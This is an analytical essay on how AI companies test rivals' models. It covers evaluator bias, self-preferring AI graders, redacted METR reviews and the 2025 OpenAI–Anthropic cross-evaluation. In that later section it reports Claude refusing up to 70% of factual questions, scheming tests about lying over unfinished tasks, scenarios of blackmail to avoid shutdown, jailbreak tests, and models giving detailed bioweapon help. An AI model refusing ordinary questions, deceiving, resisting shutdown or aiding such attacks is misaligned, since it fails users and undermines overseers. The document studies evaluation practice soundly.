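The same scores would be misleading if used for another purpose. They underestimate what an attacker could get out of Kimi K2 by retraining it. If OpenAI had used them to advertise gpt-oss as the best open model for biologists, the unequal treatment would have helped the company. A developer that wanted to make a rival's model look more dangerous could reverse OpenAI's approach by fine-tuning the rival's open weights and testing its own model as released. A reader needs to know both which model got more effort and what the company concluded from the difference in scores to work out the direction of the bias.

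### Familiarity with one's own model

A company usually gets better performance from its own model than from a rival's, even when it tries to test both fairly. Its staff know which instructions their model responds to, which tools it was trained to use and what a malfunction looks like. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own chat format, harmony, and the model card calls it "critical" to deploy the models properly for their best performance. For example, in a long conversation the software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. A competitor who overlooked this could underestimate the model's abilities and might never notice.

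OpenAI had the same difficulty with other companies' models. According to the model card, the browsing software used for DeepSeek R1-0528 in the SecureBio tests "introduced some uncertainty", which was one reason OpenAI ran follow-up comparisons.

Unfamiliarity makes a rival's model look less capable, so it works against a peer company that hopes to show how dangerous that model is. This makes a high capability score from a competitor somewhat more believable than a low one. A clumsy tester can easily get a low score by accident. To get a falsely high one, something else has to go wrong, such as lenient marking or a browsing tool that finds the answers online. (OpenAI blocked certain websites for this reason.)

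A rival model's low score needs more suspicion than a high one, especially if the tester wants to advertise its own model as more capable. The tester's commercial interest and its unfamiliarity with the rival's model then both tend to lower the score. Neither OpenAI document estimates how many points the rivals lost this way, so a reader can't correct for it.

### AI models that grade their own developer's work

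OpenAI also used its own models as graders. GPT-4o graded the short answers on ProtocolQA, and a version of o1-preview graded the long-form answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. If these graders favored answers from OpenAI's models, gpt-oss and o3 would have gained points that other companies' models did not.

A grader's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because a grader that rates its own answers highly may be correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a model's marks for its own answers with independent judgements of the same answers. Because graders make more mistakes on hard questions, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes also testing whether a model favours its own wrong answer more than it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

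*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. GPT and Claude graders also tended to favour other models from their own family, and GPT-4o is in this position when it grades gpt-oss. But older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop AI graders from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Removing the names eliminated only about 8% of the bias, so the graders were mostly responding to something in the answers themselves. A marking scheme may not be enough either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026)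 cites research by Pombal and colleagues that found graders favoured models from their own family even when marking with rubrics.

Other results suggest that graders often favor their own model family only slightly. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders raised the win rates of their own families by 3.8% and 2.6% compared with other graders, while a Qwen grader lowered its family's by 2.8%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three families, and the largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations. For tasks that combine images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every grader, strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively low in GPT-4o.

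None of these experiments used biological risk tests, where a grader usually checks for specific facts and its preferences matter less. A bias of a few points would still be about as large as gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. It would again have weakened OpenAI's argument for release, because a grader that favors its own developer's model makes that model look more dangerous on a capability test. Multiple-choice tests avoid this bias.

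### Drug trials paid for by one manufacturer

Medicine has far better data on how much an interested party's choices affect a comparison, because drug companies have funded trials of their products against competitors' for decades. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drug names and doses hidden, and rated the sponsor's drug as better in 27 of them (90%). Trials of the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had funded them.

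Heres and colleagues then looked for choices that could explain this. A prominent one was dosage, which plays much the same part in a drug trial as elicitation does in testing an AI model. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested 4 to 8 mg of risperidone a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit at higher doses, yet some later trials allowed up to 12 mg. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. Several trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg and so excluded the more effective 20 mg dose.

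The reviewers could not prove that these doses changed the results, and they thought most of the problems were subtle rather than attempts to mislead. They suggested asking the competitor how to dose its drug, because the manufacturer "knows its properties best".

A later review covered many areas of medicine and included trials that companies had not funded. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and selected those that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of these 319 trials. The result was favourable to the experimental treatment in 83.3% of the company-funded trials and in 58.6% of those funded only by non-profit institutions. After adjusting for trial design and size, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with company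 funding as without it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Companies testing medical treatments got the result they wanted most often, in 55 of 57 trials, when the trial was designed to show that a new treatment was about as good as an old one, or at least not much worse. A claim that an AI model poses low marginal risk follows the same logic. The tester also chooses what counts as "not much worse", and a developer that sets this margin after seeing the scores can nearly always pass.

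*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Company studies did no worse on most of these checks and did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment), so a method that looks careful is only weak evidence that sponsorship did not affect the result.

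There is much less evidence on harms, which are closer to what a biological risk test measures. The same review found a risk ratio of 1.37, but from only four papers, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. That range is compatible with a large bias in either direction or with none.

Companies may also pay for trials they expect to win. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, reduced this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different funders. A drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor, for instance, beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker but in one of three trials with other funding.

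Oostrom found that the observable features of the trials did not explain the gap, but that selective publication was important. An AI company can be selective in the same way if it runs a rival's model through ten tests and publishes only the four that suit its argument, even if every setting in those four is fair.

### Weak baselines in machine-learning papers

Researchers can produce a similar pattern without working for a competitor. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids and compared its speed with that of standard numerical methods. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning they did not give the standard method a fair chance.

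McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair if the two methods ran at equal accuracy or for an equal time, and if the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. They required equal accuracy or time because a standard method can be much faster if it is allowed to be less precise. Papers that met both conditions tended to report smaller improvements.

The reviewers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original paper, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. The ten came mostly from well-known papers on relatively simple problems, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. The review also had no comparison group of researchers without a stake in the result, so it can't show how much of the original baselines' weakness came from wanting to win and how much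 from not knowing the older methods well.

The first rule is easy to apply to AI evaluations, where it would mean giving each model the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same elicitation effort. OpenAI openly broke this rule in its comparison, in a way that made its own release harder to justify. Most of the drug companies and machine-learning researchers in these reviews wanted their own product to score higher, whereas a developer arguing that a release is safe wants its own model to score lower, or its rivals' to score higher. The reviews are good evidence that comparisons tend to favour whoever runs them, but their percentages can't be used to adjust a biological risk score.

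McGreivy and Hakim could also check their suspicions directly, because anyone can run a standard numerical method. Outsiders can rarely check a suspicion that a company tested a rival's closed model carelessly.

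## Why companies withhold their testing methods and safeguards

When a company tests a rival's closed model, a weak test is sometimes the best it can do because the rival withheld what a better test required. Repeating a biological evaluation faithfully requires much more than the published score. The tested company usually holds at least five of the things needed, and a competitor could use each of them for other purposes.

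| What the replicator needs | What a rival could do with it | What the replicator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version | Train its own model on the answers, or measure exactly how far ahead the other company is | It can't tell ignorance from refusal |
| Prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods | Improve its own products, since the same methods often bring out other abilities | A low score may reflect the set-up and not the model |
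| Test items and scoring guides | Train its own model on the questions, by accident or on purpose | It has to use a different test, so a different result proves little |
| Filter settings | Copy the design, or publicise the gaps | It sees which requests get through but not why |
| Decision thresholds | Guess when a model will launch, or announce that the company has broken its own rule | It can repeat the score but not the conclusion |

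Handing over a helpful-only version of a model carries the most danger, because a thief who copied it would have a capable model that refuses very little. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the model on its own computers and letting the replicator query it there. But the developer can then read every question, so the replicator's test is no longer secret. A decision threshold, by contrast, may be a single number that is useless to a thief, so a company that withholds both the model and the threshold needs a separate reason for each.

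### Reasons for refusing

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it does not publish all of its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Companies have a good commercial reason to keep elicitation methods from competitors, because these methods are rarely specific to biology. A technique that helps a model plan a long laboratory task may also help it with a long programming task, and a rival could sell that ability. The commercial reason is much weaker when the person asking works for a regulator, or for a non-profit that sells no models and has signed a confidentiality agreement.

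The danger of spreading hazardous biological information is mainly a reason to withhold material from the public. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some details of these tests could help people misuse AI systems. For instance, a scoring guide for a laboratory plan may list the steps that matter most. A large rival with its own biosecurity staff probably has similar material already, so showing the guide to a few of those staff would add little danger. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit such details from the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

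Sharing a secret with another organisation gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses.

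A developer can reasonably ask for strong precautions before it shares anything. METR, for example, says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its answers. If a replicator takes similar precautions, a developer that still withholds information has to explain what risk remains.

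Competition law matters mostly when the company repeating an evaluation is a rival. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Competitors who exchange sensitive commercial information can break these rules or create evidence of an illegal agreement. Future prices, costs and launch plans carry the most risk. A guide for scoring a biological evaluation contains none of these, so competition law gives a company little reason to withhold one. Sharing an unreleased model's scores together with the threshold that would delay its release comes much closer to sharing a launch plan. Two developers would run a greater legal risk if they agreed to hold back their models until both had passed a test, because they would be agreeing to limit what they sell.

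Competition law also limits the sensitive data that companies planning a merger can share. They often use a "clean team" of outside advisers, or of staff with no part in commercial decisions, to study the data and pass on only its conclusions. Two AI developers could do the same with test results. Competition law is therefore a reason to control who sees the material, but rarely a reason to withhold it from a government institute or a non-profit.

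Companies may withhold details to avoid embarrassment, though they don't give this as a reason. A full description might reveal that the testers ran each question only once, that the expert baseline came from a handful of people, or that the company moved its threshold after seeing the score. A single redaction can serve both this motive and a legitimate one.

### What published reports leave out

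Companies sometimes leave out details that were never secret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues. Google DeepMind left out the human baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test, although the other two companies included it. Neither trade secrets nor biosecurity can explain the omission, which probably happened because nobody thought the baseline was important.

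Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but the documentation for any single test met fewer. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, at least in part, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. These included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. A replicator needs all three, and companies could have different reasons for leaving each one out:

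- **Sample questions.** A company may fear that a question will give away something dangerous or end up in training data. One question reveals little, though, and OpenAI published examples in 2024 with sensitive details removed. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.
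- **Elicitation details.** These could help an attacker or a competitor, so the case for secrecy is stronger. The comparison recommends showing them to an independent party, which can then publicly confirm that the company followed good practice.
- **Conditions for a different conclusion.** These contain no biology and no engineering. They would, however, make it easier for outsiders to catch a company changing its mind, and some companies prefer to weigh all the evidence together without a fixed rule.

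Even a disclosed detail can mislead someone trying to repeat a test. OpenAI ran the virology test in a format where the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a format where the model must pick every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A rival using the recommended format would have found a lower score for o3 and an improvement over o1 that OpenAI's test missed. A careful reader could have explained the difference because OpenAI had stated its format, but would have had no way to trace it to an undisclosed prompt.

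The comparison covered only three reports, all from companies that were already among the most open, and its findings are more than a year old. Reporting seems to have improved somewhat, since Meta and Reflection both explained in 2026 how they counted refusals. Other gaps remain for good reasons. For example, leaving indicators out of Reflection's marking scheme was a sensible precaution, but it limits how well an outsider can check the marking.

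Anthropic now gives selected reviewers a fuller version of a document than the one it publishes. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive other data. Readers of the public version depend on what the reviewer is allowed to say about the private one.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

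In 2025, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to comment on its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the text METR published afterwards.

OpenAI gave METR's reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that its researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. The reviewers also met the researchers to ask questions. METR didn't run the tests itself, but it saw far more than a peer company normally would.

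METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations, meaning measures to reduce the danger. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the company's threat model assumed.

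METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on mitigation and three requests for other information. It marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had taken up nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight as taken up and one more as partially addressed, which may explain the difference.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test about errors in laboratory procedures. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so METR thought ProtocolQA might determine whether a model counted as "High" and asked for further checks on it. OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. Fixing the test should have lowered scores and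 the new training data should have raised them, so METR's recommendations did not all favor the same result.

METR asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for its "High" threshold. OpenAI answered that it decided through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

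Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results, and it persuades outsiders only if someone independent can confirm that the criteria didn't change. METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they shared them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that used them. OpenAI could have done this without revealing a training method or a dangerous procedure. It might still have worried about being held to account, because readers could treat a rough guide as a binding promise.

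OpenAI also asked METR to remove a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier version, because OpenAI considers unreleased drafts confidential. METR had included the mention in its own first draft, while discussing how OpenAI had responded on the thresholds. METR removed it, disclosed the removal in a footnote, and said its conclusions had not changed.

Confidential drafts are normal, and researchers revise them for many innocent reasons. But this passage concerned the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully carried out, and readers can't find out what changed. Because of the footnote, they at least know to read the passage with caution.

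### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR had much deeper access at Anthropic in 2026 but could publish less of what it learned. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

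METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A table describes what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

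Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was free to publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be right, but readers can't check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A redaction notice also doesn't cover everything outsiders don't see, because a company can narrow a review early enough that it has nothing to redact later. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI had similarly narrowed its review guidelines by removing mitigations.

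The assessment concerned AI research, not biology, so only some of its lessons carry over. Internal measures of training progress could plainly help a competitor build better models, but a virology test score could not, so a developer that withheld one for Anthropic's reason would need to explain the connection. The reason fits biological elicitation better, because a fine-tuning method or a set of tools may be useful for many tasks. Some biological test material could also directly help an attacker, a danger largely absent from the AI research assessment. The basic arrangement would be the same in biology, with an outsider seeing the evidence, the public getting the conclusion, and the tested company deciding what else to publish.

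### Telling a legitimate reason from a convenient one

A company's reason for withholding information may not apply to everyone who requests it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for METR's complete report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with one general explanation, that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She declined to provide the material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

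Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but that it did not rule out showing it to the parliamentary committee in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to do so. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since a committee may not have precautions like METR's, but White's letter did not make that argument. Her reason better explains why Anthropic won't publish the evidence than why the committee, which doesn't build AI models, can't read it.

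Readers can also ask whether an omission makes the company look better. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private version's leading indicators.

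The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the judgment was. Telling readers that the answer might be above 2 would have given competitors little they could use. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Commercial sensitivity can explain why the underlying measurements were missing, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out the uncertainty. A biology report could make the same mistake if it described a model as "below the threshold" without stating by how much.

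The best check is for someone independent to read both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, and judged that the redactions were on balance justified. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. An outside review therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer approved of the omissions.

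Redactions often don't affect an evaluation's conclusions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who worked on the evaluation's publication, listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar assurance, except where it explicitly notes otherwise. These cases make a redaction in itself less suspicious. The November 2026 assessment is unusual by comparison, because the missing evidence was what had most persuaded the reviewers.

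METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it is not a fully independent judge of them. SecureBio has its own rules on redaction, but any evaluator that needs a developer's permission has some reason to soften its criticism of what the developer removes.

### Why a competitor sees the least

Other AI developers are among those best able to judge whether a company has tested its model properly, because they fine-tune similar models, build similar tools and know how a test can fail without anyone noticing. They could also benefit most from a rival's methods. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping these companies, and it had restricted OpenAI's access to its models in 2025.

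A clean team would only partly help. METR can keep what it learns about "playful-panda" among a few researchers, none of whom has a competing model to improve. An elicitation specialist at a peer company would probably go back to working on that company's own model and couldn't forget a useful technique. The company could assign people who never work on its models, but they would be less likely to spot a weak test.

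When a company withholds its testing methods, a peer company usually has to guess how it drew out the model's abilities. A low score may mean the peer guessed badly, while the tested company can dispute a high score by saying the peer didn't follow the original method, and nobody outside can settle the argument. The company doing the repeat testing can also withhold its methods. Anthropic did not publish the questions behind its warning about DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could not repeat the test on its own model or on Claude.

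Open-weight models are the main exception, because a competitor can make its own helpful-only version and test it with its own best elicitation methods. The competitor still doesn't know the original test items or the developer's thresholds.

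## What happens when two companies test each other

In reciprocal testing, two companies test each other's models. A developer that would otherwise refuse a competitor access to its models may agree if it gets the same access in return. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025) through a public API, the interface that lets software query a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

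Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, because these would have interrupted the tests. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place. This gave the testers more access than a paying customer gets, but much less than a helpful-only version would have given them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published their reports on 27 August (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025). The tests mostly concerned alignment, and neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

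OpenAI used tests with fairly fixed prompts, while Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of interactions with the models, and an investigator agent ran 50 longer audits of each model. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down.

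| Tester | What it tested | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models beat o3 slightly and the other OpenAI models by more | OpenAI had first found the prompts by attacking its own models |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than Claude | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
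| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude made fewer false statements but refused up to 70% of questions | The models normally have web access |
| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about an unfinished task | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best | OpenAI had built nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models |
| Anthropic | Cooperating with harmful requests | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude or o3 | Claude models did much of the scoring |
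| Anthropic | Alignment overall | o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures | The set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models |

Each company's report included a result that favored its competitor. Anthropic ranked OpenAI's o3 above the most capable of its own models in the comparison, and OpenAI ranked Claude first on a test that OpenAI had designed.

OpenAI also corrected an error that favoured its own models, when it could have published the scores unchanged. Its jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read through the answers and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but mark politer redirections as failures, and Claude redirected more often.

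### How far the results can be compared

OpenAI warned that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models much better. It had also changed its tests as little as possible before running them on Claude.

To test how Claude handles conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that people working for the company had found while looking for ways to make particular OpenAI models misbehave. These conversations exploit known weaknesses in those models. Claude may not share those weaknesses, and may have others that the conversations don't test. The test was therefore easier for Claude, and OpenAI wrote that it had expected Claude's strong result for this reason.

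A biological safeguard test could easily mislead if a company collects the requests that got past its own model's refusals and sends them to a rival's model. The rival's model will probably refuse more of them, even if its safeguards are no better.

OpenAI gave up another advantage in a test in which each model had to act as a maths tutor without revealing the answers. Its models accept an extra layer of instructions from software developers. Claude has no such layer, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. o3 scored above 0.98 when the layer was included.

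The known problems with Anthropic's tests mostly put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The text-based set-up didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have hurt the reasoning models. Claude models also summarised and scored much of the output, and AI graders often favour models from their own family. o3 beat Claude Opus 4 despite these disadvantages, which makes this finding one of the more believable in either report.

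The grader's bias could have contributed to the findings against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so those findings need more support. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests provide some, because they used different methods and also found these two models easier to break than the reasoning models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument for comparing findings, that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone".

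Being candid carried fairly little risk in this case, however. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, and said in its report that the new model was better on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic's harshest findings were about models that OpenAI was already replacing. The exchange can't show how either company would have reacted to a bad report on a model it was about to launch.

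### What the exchange covered in biology

OpenAI reported no biological test of the Claude models, but in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, simulated users asked for help with developing biological weapons, drug synthesis and terrorist attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with these kinds of requests, often when the user did little more than ask directly.

Anthropic tested whether the models were willing to answer. It did not measure whether the answers were correct or would have helped a novice, and neither company repeated any of the other's biological evaluations. Some safeguards outside the models were also off, so an ordinary ChatGPT user might not have received the same answers. The result is a reason to worry about the refusals trained into three models, but it is not evidence of whether any of them had reached a capability threshold.

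OpenAI's o3, the more capable model, was also the more cautious one. It had done well on OpenAI's own biology tests, and in Anthropic's simulations it resisted misuse about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

### The access dispute and the second agreement

In late July 2025, while the companies were preparing these reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Wired's report that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product". An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched.

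OpenAI disagreed about what its staff had been doing. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the access was for industry-standard benchmarking and improving safety. OpenAI also told Wired that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic replied that it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That promise depends on a distinction that is hard to apply. A company that compares its unreleased model with Claude on biology questions learns both how safe the two models are and where its own is behind. The query logs could look the same whichever it wanted to find out. Anthropic would be entitled to enforce its terms against real misuse, but being able to cut off a tester at any time gives a company leverage over that tester, even if it never mentions the possibility.

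TechCrunch reported that the cut-off affected a different OpenAI team from the one that ran the safety tests. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cut-off and the tests were unrelated. He called for more testing between rivals and said the industry needed a way to set safety standards despite the money at stake and the competition for staff and users. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

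The companies have not announced a second completed exchange. They came close to one in 2026, as The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the draft terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

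Fortune stated in March 2026 that the two companies had tested each other's models before release. But every model in the 2025 exchange was already public, and the later draft also excluded unreleased models. The timing matters because a company that gets test results before release can still delay the launch or add safeguards to it.

Nobody has publicly explained why the second agreement failed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a piece for investors, suggests two reasons, one of which is distillation, in which the tester trains a cheaper model on the answers it collects.

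The other possible explanation is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, a court may later read the warning. The first company to join a testing scheme creates records that it could have avoided by staying out. Both explanations are plausible, but they are Ehsan's guesses, and the actual reasons for the decision remain unknown.

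Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has argued for testing before release. In July 2026 he said that rival companies should review each other's most advanced models, with government intervening only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He repeated the proposal at a conference in September, where he responded to the fear of copying by saying that companies could audit the tester's query logs, which should reveal attempted distillation (李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*). He also wanted companies to publish their safety-testing tools.

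An audit would catch large-scale copying more easily than it would catch a company making a few useful observations about its rival's strengths. It would also show the tested company every question, and publishing the tools would reveal the questions before the test began. A developer could then train its model to refuse the exact biology questions on the test.

Anthropic has also tested rivals' models without an exchange, as Meta and Reflection did. In its summer 2026 study of how AI agents misbehave, it ran simulations on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026).

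### Retaliation and mutual leniency

Reciprocity can lead companies to overstate or understate the risks of each other's models. A company that receives a harsh report may retaliate with another, whether or not the other company's model deserves it, which can make that model look more dangerous than it is. Or each company may go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment, which can make both models look safer than they are.

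Leniency is much harder to notice than hostility, because two companies that criticise each other harshly draw attention, while two favourable reports look like good news. Each company could be lenient without falsifying anything or discussing it with the other. It could allow the other's model fewer attempts, leave out the tests most likely to produce worrying results, or describe a serious weakness as "room for improvement".

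A simple repeated game shows when such an understanding can last. Two companies test each other once per round, and each can either publish an adverse finding or be lenient. Three quantities matter:

- g is the one-time gain from publishing an adverse finding about the rival, for example in sales or political influence.
- b is the value per round of being treated gently by the rival.
- δ is the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1.

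Suppose that after one adverse finding, the rival is never lenient again. The company that published it gains g now and loses b in every later round. From today's point of view, those losses add up to

δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ)

Leniency therefore lasts if

g ≤ δb/(1 − δ)

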